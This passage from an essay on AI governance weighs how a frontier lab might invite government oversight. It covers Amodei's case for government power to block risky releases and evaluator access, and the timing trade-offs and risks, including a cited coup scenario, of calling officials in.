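A lab can also invite government oversight, and Amodei has publicly argued for part of this. In a passage Lifland quotes, he writes that the government should be able to block both releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined administrative process. He would also require every frontier company to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models. He expects disputed judgments and many other problems, but thinks this is still better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own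 work.

If a lab invites the government in, officials do not need time to notice the model, and they can verify its abilities faster because the staff can show them what it does. The government can also guard the lab against spies and saboteurs, offer to negotiate with China, and make competitors slow down too, none of which the lab can do for itself. For a lab that wants a long pause, slowing competitors may be worth more than its entire lead, since a pause by one company alone ends when the next one catches up.

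A lab that invites the government in can't withdraw the invitation. Once officials know what the model can do, they can copy it, take it or order the lab to speed up, and the managers' only leverage is their staff's goodwill. A lab that calls early would have more influence over the terms, because the government would still need it to finish the work, but officials might not yet believe it. If it waits until the capability is obvious, they will believe it but have less reason to compromise. A private arrangement with the president would be the quickest option, but it could lead to the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.
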